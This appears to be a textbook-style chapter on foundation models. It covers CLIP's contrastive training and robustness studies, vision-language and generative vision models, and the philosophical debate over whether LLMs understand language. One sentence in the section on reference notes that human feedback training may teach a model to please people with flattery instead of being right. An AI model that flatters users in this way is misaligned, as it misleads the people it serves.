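In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and more than 100 colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation models" for models like these, which developers train on broad data, usually without labels, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. BERT and GPT-3 are examples, as is CLIP, which sorts images into categories named in words. The Stanford group chose "foundation" to suggest something unfinished that other things rest on.

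"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) warned mainly about homogenisation, the reliance of many systems on the same few models. By 2021, nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5, so a flaw in one of these could end up in hundreds of products whose developers had never examined it.

The harm can be greater than the average error rate suggests. Suppose three employers screen job applications with separate systems, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, all three employers reject only one good candidate in 1,000. If they have all adapted the same model and it makes the same errors for each of them, they all reject one in ten. Each employer would see the same error rate in both cases, so testing a single product would not reveal the difference.

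## Images and captions, from 2021

Photographs on the web often come with text, such as a title, a caption or a hidden description for blind users. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that learns about pictures from this text instead of a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training set of 400 million pictures, each paired with its text. OpenAI gathered them by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The collection was about 300 times as large as the ImageNet competition's training set, and nobody checked it by hand.

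### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI first used such pairs to train a network to write the caption for each picture, but training was slow. Many different captions would suit the same photograph of a cat, so the exact words are hard to predict. CLIP is trained on the easier task of matching a batch of captions to a batch of pictures. It needed about a twelfth as many training pictures as the caption-writing network to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet.

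CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors with the same number of entries. To compare a picture with a caption, CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the products, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1. It then multiplies all the similarities by a factor that training adjusts along with the weights.

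Here is a made-up batch of three pairs, in which each score is the similarity multiplied by 10. For example, the giraffe photograph and its caption have a similarity of 0.1, so their score is 1.

| | "my cat on the sofa" | "giraffe at the zoo" | "new bike" | Probability of the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Giraffe photograph | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Bicycle photograph | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.91 |
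| Probability of the right photograph | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.91 | |

A softmax along each row turns the scores into probabilities for the captions, and a softmax down each column does the same for the photographs. If s_ij is the score for picture i and caption j in a batch of N pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( e^{s_ii} / Σ_j e^{s_ij} ) + log( e^{s_ii} / Σ_j e^{s_ji} ) ]

This is the same loss the image classifier used, applied once to the rows and once to the columns. The six probabilities in the table give an average loss of 0.50, while guessing would give log 3, or 1.10. Most of the loss comes from the giraffe photograph, which the network has matched with the cat caption. The next training step moves the photograph's vector towards its own caption's and away from the cat caption's.

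In a batch of three image-caption pairs, telling animals from bicycles is almost enough to match each image to its caption. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, which contain many cats, so the network also has to recognise other details, such as a sofa. Picking one caption out of 32,768 provides up to 15 bits of information, compared with ten for an ImageNet label, and the wrong captions change with every batch.

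### Categories in writing

To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions that a developer has written. For ImageNet, there are 1,000 captions, such as "A photo of a tabby cat." The text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and CLIP chooses the category whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. These text vectors serve the same purpose as the weights in AlexNet's last layer, but nobody has to train them. To add a giraffe category, a developer only has to write "A photo of a giraffe."

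Writing full sentences instead of bare category names, and averaging the vectors of 80 different sentences for each category, raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five points. As in older classifiers, the probabilities add up to 1 over whatever names the developer has supplied, even if none of them fits.

CLIP's best version got 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures right with its first answer. The original ResNet-50 matched that score, but only after training on all of the ImageNet competition's labelled examples. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, compared the model with ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet score, on test sets that differ from ImageNet's ordinary photographs.

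| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Re-collected ImageNet pictures | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that test includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The other rows don't have this bias. The two networks scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed by 40 points on ObjectNet.

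OpenAI then trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled examples. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Presumably much of what CLIP learned from the labels applied only to ImageNet.

CLIP scored only 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a simple classifier working directly from the pixels, because its training data contained hardly any similar images. It was also poor at counting objects and at detecting tumours in images of lymph-node tissue.

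CLIP also took shortcuts. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% probability. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words is usually a good way to find the right caption.

CLIP also handles word order poorly. In 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues published Winoground, a test with 400 sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions in each set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A standard version of CLIP matched everything correctly in 8% of the sets. Guessing would get about 17% right, and people got 85.5%. A training batch seldom contains two captions made of the same words, so CLIP could usually match captions to pictures in training without learning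 what word order meant. The networks tested on HANS had ignored word order for much the same reason.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in many ways, so its results on the shifted tests could have had several causes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five of them: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions used in training, the written categories used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

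They needed a measure that did not simply reward higher accuracy on ImageNet. For networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the ordinary test predicts accuracy on a shifted one along a nearly straight line, as it did for the re-collected pictures. "Effective robustness" is how far a network f lies above that line:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

where β is the line's prediction. For the re-collected ImageNet pictures, the line from the 2019 study predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.7 points. ResNet-101's was about zero.

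Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation. Training a network on a random subset of a collection lowers its accuracy but keeps it on the same line.

To separate the effect of captions from that of pictures, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained one network on these captions with CLIP's method and another on the usual labels for the same pictures. On most tests the two networks had similar effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

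The network trained on captions did worse in this test, scoring 31.5% on ImageNet, while the one trained on labels scored 48.7%. When the team replaced the captions with "A photo of a" followed by the category name, CLIP's method scored 50.5%. All these networks were weak, and the caption-trained one recognised under 3% of the sketches, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from language.

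A second experiment instead kept the varied pictures and removed nearly all the language. It used 15 million Flickr pictures that nobody had selected to match ImageNet's categories. The team first trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet.

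Changing the written categories in more than a hundred ways made no real difference, and neither did training on ImageNet with other contrastive losses, so the remaining explanation was the pictures. On this account, language mattered indirectly, because captions let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of varied pictures without agreeing on a list of categories or paying people to sort the pictures into them.

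### Sketches in the training data

Training on varied pictures might teach a network what a dog looks like in general, so that it can recognise one in a sketch. Or the web collection might just contain many sketches of dogs, in which case the sketch test is no longer out-of-distribution for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for test pictures in LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate, but only 35% of those with no close match.

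They then removed every picture that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was, about 8.3 million out of 201 million. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. Near-copies of the test sketches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

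But removing sketches that resemble the test sketches leaves many others. Some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings, clip art and so on) or unclear, and used most of these to train classifiers that could sort the whole collection. They found that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 clean-up, more than 11 million, were renditions.

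This time the team kept only the 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs and trained CLIP on them. They compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the tests, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Training set | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
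|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained no drawings. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. Worse pictures overall can't explain the loss, because the photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs than the model trained on a random sample, and swapping in 13 million renditions restored the lost accuracy.

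This is good evidence that CLIP recognised sketches mainly because it had trained on sketches and similar pictures. The ObjectNet result still holds, though, because the photograph-only CLIP was as far above ImageNet's line as the ordinary one on ObjectNet and the other shifted tests made of photographs. Variety among the training photographs seems to have been enough for CLIP to recognise objects lying on their side in a bedroom.

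### New styles and new combinations

The results of the two experiments are consistent if CLIP can combine what it has learnt separately. A network trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might then recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller models whose training pictures they could control completely. They added up to five other styles to a base of photographs: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. All the models in the table below were trained on photographs of everything in the test.

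| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches, % |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of some other things in the list of answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches only of things outside the list of answers | 36.9 |
| The same, plus sketches of the things tested | 44.3 |

Training on clip art and paintings helped with sketches, so CLIP does generalise to a style absent from its training data, though not as well as if it had trained on that style. Oddly, adding sketches of other things made the network slightly worse at sketches (third row). Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If the training sketches cover only half the possible answers, the fact that an image is a sketch becomes evidence for that half. The fourth row supports their explanation, because sketches of things outside the list of answers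 can't create this shortcut, and adding them helped a lot.

A model trained on doodles of only some categories correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles in those categories but 1.7% in the others, which it had seen in photographs, paintings and sketches. In a similar model, the team found that doodles shared fewer of the important neurons with other styles. The network had apparently learnt to recognise doodles separately, so its training on paintings and photographs was of little use.

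### Does language help at all?

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures. These too became more robust when the mixtures included more styles, as Fang's team would have predicted, but CLIP did consistently better. Kempf's team attributed this to CLIP's richer captions.

Captions seem to matter for rare categories. Web collections have many pictures of some things and very few of others, and a classifier trained on them tends to favour the common ones. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP did this much less, and that more descriptive captions made it more accurate and less biased towards common categories. However, part of the benefit came from the way CLIP trains. Each batch contains only some of the categories, so CLIP does not always have to choose between a rare category and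 the common ones. When Wen and colleagues had an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of the categories at each step, its bias fell to about the level of CLIP trained on simple template captions.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added language to ordinary classifiers without using any captions. They wrote a description of each category, such as a kind of dog, and had a language model turn it into a vector. They then added a second term to the loss:

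L = L_cls + λ L_align

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by λ, is large when two pictures have similar vectors but their categories' descriptions do not, or the reverse. The descriptions add information that plain labels lack, such as that a husky is more like a wolf than like a teapot.

A small network trained this way scored 15.0% on the test of paintings, toys and other renditions, up from 10.6%. Its ordinary accuracy also rose, from 58.7% to 65.6%, so some of the gain on renditions may be what any network with better ordinary accuracy would show. Measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy on renditions beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, would have separated that part of the gain from the rest.

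The team used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds to test a familiar shortcut, classifying the background instead of the bird. In training, water birds appeared over water and land birds over land. When tested on water birds over land, the ordinary classifier was right 12.5% of the time, and language guidance raised that to 18.2%. Even with guidance, the network was still mostly classifying the background. Language seems to help a little with the shortcut problem, but much less than varied pictures do.

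### How a picture enters a language model

CLIP can score how well a sentence fits a picture, but it can't write one. To generate text from pictures, developers connected image encoders to LLMs. LLaVA-1.5, a simple example and an open model from 2023, scales a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each of the 576 patches, and a small network converts these to vectors of the same length as the LLM's token vectors.

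The LLM then receives 576 picture tokens followed by the words of the question, and its attention layers mix information between all of them as they would between words. Training still uses the next-token loss on the words of the answer. The weights for "giraffe" can now depend on a patch of spotted neck as well as on nearby text, though philosophers disagree about whether that makes a model's words refer to things in the world.

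Gowda and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They passed each picture's vector through a frozen block of a language model before classifying it, with small trained layers on either side of the block to make the sizes fit. Accuracy on the water birds over land rose to 20.2%, about the same as with the descriptions. So the block was useful for pictures even though its weights had not been adjusted for the classifier.

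LLaVA can take picture tokens as input but cannot produce them, because they are not in its vocabulary. Some models convert each piece of a picture to the nearest entry in a learnt list. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, represents a picture as 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192 entries. It can then predict picture tokens one after another, as it does with text.

### Drawing the answer

Many computer vision tasks, such as tracing the outline of every car in a street, have answers that are awkward to put into words. Until recently, each task had its own specialised network. Image and video generators could instead be used to draw the answers.

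In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, Google's video generator, on visual tasks without further training. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and Veo produced an eight-second video. To find edges, for instance, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away. They generated 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

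Veo 3 could remove noise, trace objects, and show paper burning or a burrito being rolled. It also recognised the cat's shape in a picture that combined a cat's outline with the texture of something else. ResNet-50 had classified pictures of this kind by texture. At detecting edges, Veo 3 scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised network. Some of its edges were counted as errors only because the people who marked the test pictures had not traced every leaf.

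These scores are generous. The 0.77 is the best of ten attempts, and choosing the best one requires knowing the right answer. In the informal tests, Wiedemer and colleagues took one success in 12 attempts as a sign that Veo had the ability. A language model also rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and the team thinks the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles.

The maze results are harder to explain away, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

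Veo's training videos affected its performance. It traced objects better when the instruction asked for a green background (0.74) than for a white one (0.66), perhaps because film-makers often use green screens. Its training data may also have included videos of people solving mazes, which are common online, but Google has published little about which videos it used.

### Vision Banana and the specialists

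In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google gave Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, a little more training on its usual data mixed with a small share of vision tasks. They called the result Vision Banana. The method resembles the instruction tuning of GPT-3, except that the outputs are images.

A typical instruction asks the model to paint every skateboard pure yellow. A program then finds the skateboards' outlines by collecting the pixels that are close to yellow. To show distances, the model paints a map whose colours a program can convert back to metres. The model uses the same weights for every task, and only the instruction changes. In blind comparisons, people liked its ordinary pictures about as much as Nano Banana Pro's, so it had not become a specialist in these tasks.

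The usual score for outlines is the area where the model's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together. If a car covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 of them plus 20 pixels of road, the score is 80/120, or 67%. Cityscapes, a standard test, averages this score over 19 street-scene categories, such as road, person and sky.

The table compares Vision Banana with models that were not trained on the test's own dataset (third column) and models that were (fourth column). The tests use slightly different versions of the overlap score, and the third test also counts whether the model finds the right objects.

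| Test | Vision Banana | Best rival without that training | Best rival with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| An object from its description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Every example of a named thing (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| An object from an indirect description (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 |

SAM 3, which Meta built to outline objects and trained on a huge collection of outlines, scored 65.2 on Cityscapes. Vision Banana beat it on unfamiliar street scenes but finished 14 points behind SegMan, a network trained on Cityscapes itself. SegMan is still the better choice for labelling the 19 Cityscapes categories in similar pictures, though it can't label anything else. Vision Banana can also outline other things on request, such as a cat's whiskers or a restaurant menu.

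The specialists do worse than Vision Banana in the last row. This test uses indirect descriptions, such as "the food with the most vitamin C", so the model has to work out what to look for before it can outline anything. Vision Banana used Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test and a smaller Gemini model on the third. The specialists used older and weaker language models, which probably explains much of the difference.

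Vision Banana also estimated distance well. On average across four datasets, 92.9% of its estimates were within about 25% of the true distance, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3, a specialised model.

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary knowledge and that the tuning only taught it the format. Veo 3's results without any tuning make this plausible. To generate a convincing street, a model has to put the edge of a car in the right place and make distant cars smaller. The team also kept the test datasets out of the tuning, but Nano Banana Pro's original training may have included pictures from them. Google's other models labelled some of the tuning examples, so part of Vision Banana's skill may come from specialist models.

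In medicine, further training on medical images still makes a large difference. In 2025 Google compared Gemma 3, a small general model with 4 billion parameters, with MedGemma, a version it had trained further on medical images and text. On multiple-choice questions about photographs of skin conditions, Gemma 3 got 52.5% right and MedGemma 71.8%. On grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, Gemma 3 scored 14.4% and MedGemma 64.9%, while guessing among the five grades would give 20%. A larger general model might well have narrowed the gap. Unlike the 2017 skin-cancer network, which was also a specialist, MedGemma can use the same weights to answer written questions about chest X-rays and tissue slides.

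## Whether predicting words can yield understanding

Hardly anyone claimed that the skin-cancer network of 2017 understood melanoma. It gave a probability and left everything else to a doctor. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, recall that AI researchers used to agree that machines in general lacked understanding. Face-recognition software could match two photographs of the same person, but it had no information about faces being parts of bodies or about the role of smiles in conversation.

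Earlier programs that used language also raised the question. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA used simple templates to turn people's statements into questions, and some users became attached to it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a more capable program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT in 1968. It obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks.

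Those programs were fairly easy to judge, because people had written the rules and could read them. Winograd had defined words such as "red" and "block" in code, and SHRDLU could not handle anything outside what he had defined. GPT-3 is harder to judge, because nobody wrote its rules and it can produce a passable paragraph on almost any subject. Researchers had also given their tests names such as "language understanding" and "reading comprehension", so every record score looked like progress in understanding, even when it came from a shortcut.

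### The Chinese room and the look-up machine

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and sends back answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man and the books together might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the books and still not understand it.

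A year later the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. The machine could pass for a person, but Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the stored conversations. If Block is right, good conversation never proves understanding, and whether a machine understands depends partly on how it arrives at its answers.

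No LLM can be Block's machine, because the table would be far too large. GPT-1's average uncertainty on its books was equivalent to choosing among 18.4 equally likely tokens. At that rate there are about 18.4¹⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁶, plausible passages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An LLM must therefore use a more compact method than looking up whole conversations, though that method could still be shallow.

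### The octopus

Searle's argument was about all computer programs. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower one about systems trained on text alone. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which the expression e can convey the intent i, and to understand e is to work out i.

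The argument has three premises: meaning connects expressions to something outside language, a language model's training text contains only expressions, and nobody can learn a connection from data that contains only one side of it. It follows that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict one castaway's replies well enough to cut the cable and take his place. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can only send back stock praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from two sticks. The octopus has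 no idea what sticks are, and its deception fails. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

That part of the argument is much less convincing now because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, newer models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch, and the remaining question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything in themselves.

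Test results have little bearing on whether predicting words can yield understanding. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a text paired with its translation. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, either this would seem to contradict their conclusion or accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can respond to any success by saying that the task didn't require understanding, which makes the argument hard to refute but also means it predicts less.

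Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn language, which is by sharing attention with other people. Dutch children who watch German television, for instance, don't pick up German. But television has pictures as well as words, so this is evidence that children need interaction, not that they need to see what the words refer to. LLMs became fluent without interaction, so a machine evidently doesn't need everything a child needs to learn language.

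### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot", is mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger models, but it also argues that readers supply the meaning they find in a model's text. When two people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows and wants, and interprets the words accordingly. A language model strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, with no reference to meaning and no reader in mind. Until recently, all text had a human writer, so people reading the model's output still assume that someone meant something by it.

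The claim that readers tend to see intentions behind text is well supported. Mitchell and Krakauer call this habit the Eliza effect, after the chatbot. It is a good reason to distrust an impression that a model understands, but it can't show that the impression is wrong, because the same habit leads people to see intentions behind a friend's letter, where they really exist.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answered that LLMs differ from parrots in having rich internal states that cause their words. They distinguished two senses of intention. In the first, a speaker's words come from an internal representation of what the speaker means. They thought LLMs met this condition, because the networks turn text into internal states and back. In the second, a speaker plans to achieve something by speaking. They thought LLMs probably planned in some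 implicit way, though less well than people. This was a guess in 2022, but Keller and Eisenmann report later work in which a model picked out possible rhymes before starting a line of verse.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill mainly dispute the premise that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. People understand "justice" although it doesn't refer to any object, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist.

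Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent. People would still call these things stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it gets delivered. On this view, a word gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, called its conceptual role. For "postage stamp", those concepts include payment, letters and delivery.

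Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, give an example from computing. Many computers have no built-in fractions, so a programmer stores a/b as the pair (a, b) and adds pairs by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

Then (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), which means a half plus a third is five sixths. Another programmer could put the denominator first, which changes the rule to (a, b) + (c, d) = (ac, ad + cb). Now (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (1, 5), which means two plus three is five. The pair (1, 2) means a half in the first program and two in the second only because the programs use it differently.

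A model could learn such roles from text because people drew on their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. A model that has learnt that people stick stamps on letters so that the post will deliver them has part of the concept of a stamp. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, which is a real gap in its concept of one. But people used the word "water" for centuries without knowing about hydrogen and oxygen, and the word still meant something to them.

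Sceptics have several answers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even an LLM's "and" has no meaning. The word suits conceptual-role theory best because it refers to nothing and a couple of rules of logic fix its use. The paper describes a conceptual role as the part a concept plays in someone's reasoning or in guiding their actions. By that standard, putting "and" in the right places does not give it meaning unless the model also reasons with it.

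*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory has traditionally required sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Having similar vectors for similar words would therefore not be enough. On the HANS test, BERT treated "the doctor paid the actor" as implying "the actor paid the doctor", so "paid" did not have the role in BERT that it has in English. This result counts against BERT and shows that the theory can be tested.

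A harder problem is that the same relations can fit more than one world. The rule for multiplying fractions, (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd), is the same whichever number is the denominator, so a program that only multiplied would not determine whether (1, 2) meant a half or two. Text contains far more relations, but some ambiguity remains. In an exact mirror image of this world, people would use "left" for the direction that people here call right. They would write exactly the same text, and a model trained on it would have the same weights, but its "left" ought to mean the opposite direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something besides the relations must tie at least some of the representations to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that inference cannot fix meaning without some contact with the world, as when someone points and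 says "this is a cat".

### Reference through the history of training

People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, without having seen either. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attributed this to the speaker's community. Someone once named the thing, others learnt the name from them, and later speakers use it to refer to the same thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that LLMs may inherit reference in much the same way, because they are trained on what such a community has written.

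Coelho Mollo and Millière set out in more detail what an internal state needs to be about something. It has to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system has to use that information. Because a representation, unlike smoke, can be wrong, the state also needs a history that gives it a function. For example, natural selection kept certain neurons in the brain because they fire when an edge is in view. If one fires when there is no edge, it is in error.

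LLMs could meet the first condition because much of their training text is people writing about the world. The second is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards predicting the likely next token whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback, as with InstructGPT, helps meet it. When contractors rank a correct answer above a false one, training favours internal states that track the facts, and those states can then be wrong about something. The origin of the training text also settles the mirror-world case. The model's "left" means left because the people who wrote that text live in our world, not the mirror one.

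The weak point in this argument is that contractors can reward flattery, or a confident mistake that they fail to notice. Training may then give a model's internal state the function of pleasing people instead of being right. Other critics hold that a training history isn't enough for understanding without a body or intentions.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that LLMs' internal states can be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that LLMs understand anything. Referring to something does not require understanding it, since a person who overhears the name "Peano" once can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him.

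### Simple objectives and complicated processing

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing. They are replying to the common dismissal of LLMs as only predicting the next word. Evolution's objective amounts to survival and reproduction, and it produced animals that defend territories and form friendships, because those behaviours helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network might develop elaborate ways of representing a situation if they improved its predictions.

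Piantadosi and Hill use a real example, AlphaFold, which is DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion. AlphaFold had never been shown zinc ions, but it often arranged the surrounding parts of the protein correctly, with room for the ion in the right place. It was trained only to predict the shapes of single proteins, but getting those right required some chemistry.

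This refutes the "just autocomplete" argument, but it barely addresses Bender and Koller, whose thought experiment already assumes a hyper-intelligent octopus. They object that the data leave something out, and cleverer processing cannot restore missing information. The comparison with evolution also shows only that a simple objective can produce complicated processing, and experiments are needed to determine whether it has done so in a particular model.

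### Whether pictures settle it

Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to a model trained on captioned pictures, as they acknowledge. They think photographs unconnected to the text would not help, however many there were, but data that link the two might let a model learn some meaning. They make similar concessions about datasets in which people have labelled the relation between two sentences, and about code that comes with tests giving the expected output. Taken strictly, the octopus stands for a model like GPT-3 straight after pretraining, whereas InstructGPT, LLaVA and Gemini were trained on other kinds of data as well.

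Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about text, and argue that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But it would have only recordings, just as an LLM has only text, and linking one set of vectors to another does not determine what either set is about. They accept that the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does.

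This seems right about reference in principle, but it understates how much pictures help in practice. An octopus with enough captioned photographs could pick out a coconut, which Bender and Koller's octopus could not do. The connection between word and object can still be superficial, as when CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a label reading "iPod". Pictures also don't help with every word. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", which has to be connected to a sensation to be understood. Someone who thinks understanding requires sensations or intentions would not consider photographs sufficient, however many there were.

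### A divided field

In a 2022 survey, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, 51% of 480 researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". The other 49% disagreed. The sampling error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the survey doesn't show which side had the majority in the field as a whole. The question was about what is possible in principle, so someone could agree while thinking that GPT-3 understood nothing.

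Mitchell and Krakauer, who report the survey, suggest that there may be more than one kind of understanding. People rely on compact models of causes, need few examples, and can work out what would happen if something were different. The history of astronomy shows this preference for compact models, with Newton's law of gravity replacing the circles moving on circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' positions. Mitchell and Krakauer see LLMs as using a vast number of statistical correlations instead. They ask whether it still makes sense to call these correlations shortcuts if they can do everything that human concepts do. They suggest treating the result as a new, non-human form of understanding, suited to problems with a great deal of recorded knowledge. Human understanding would keep the advantage where data are scarce and the causes are clear.

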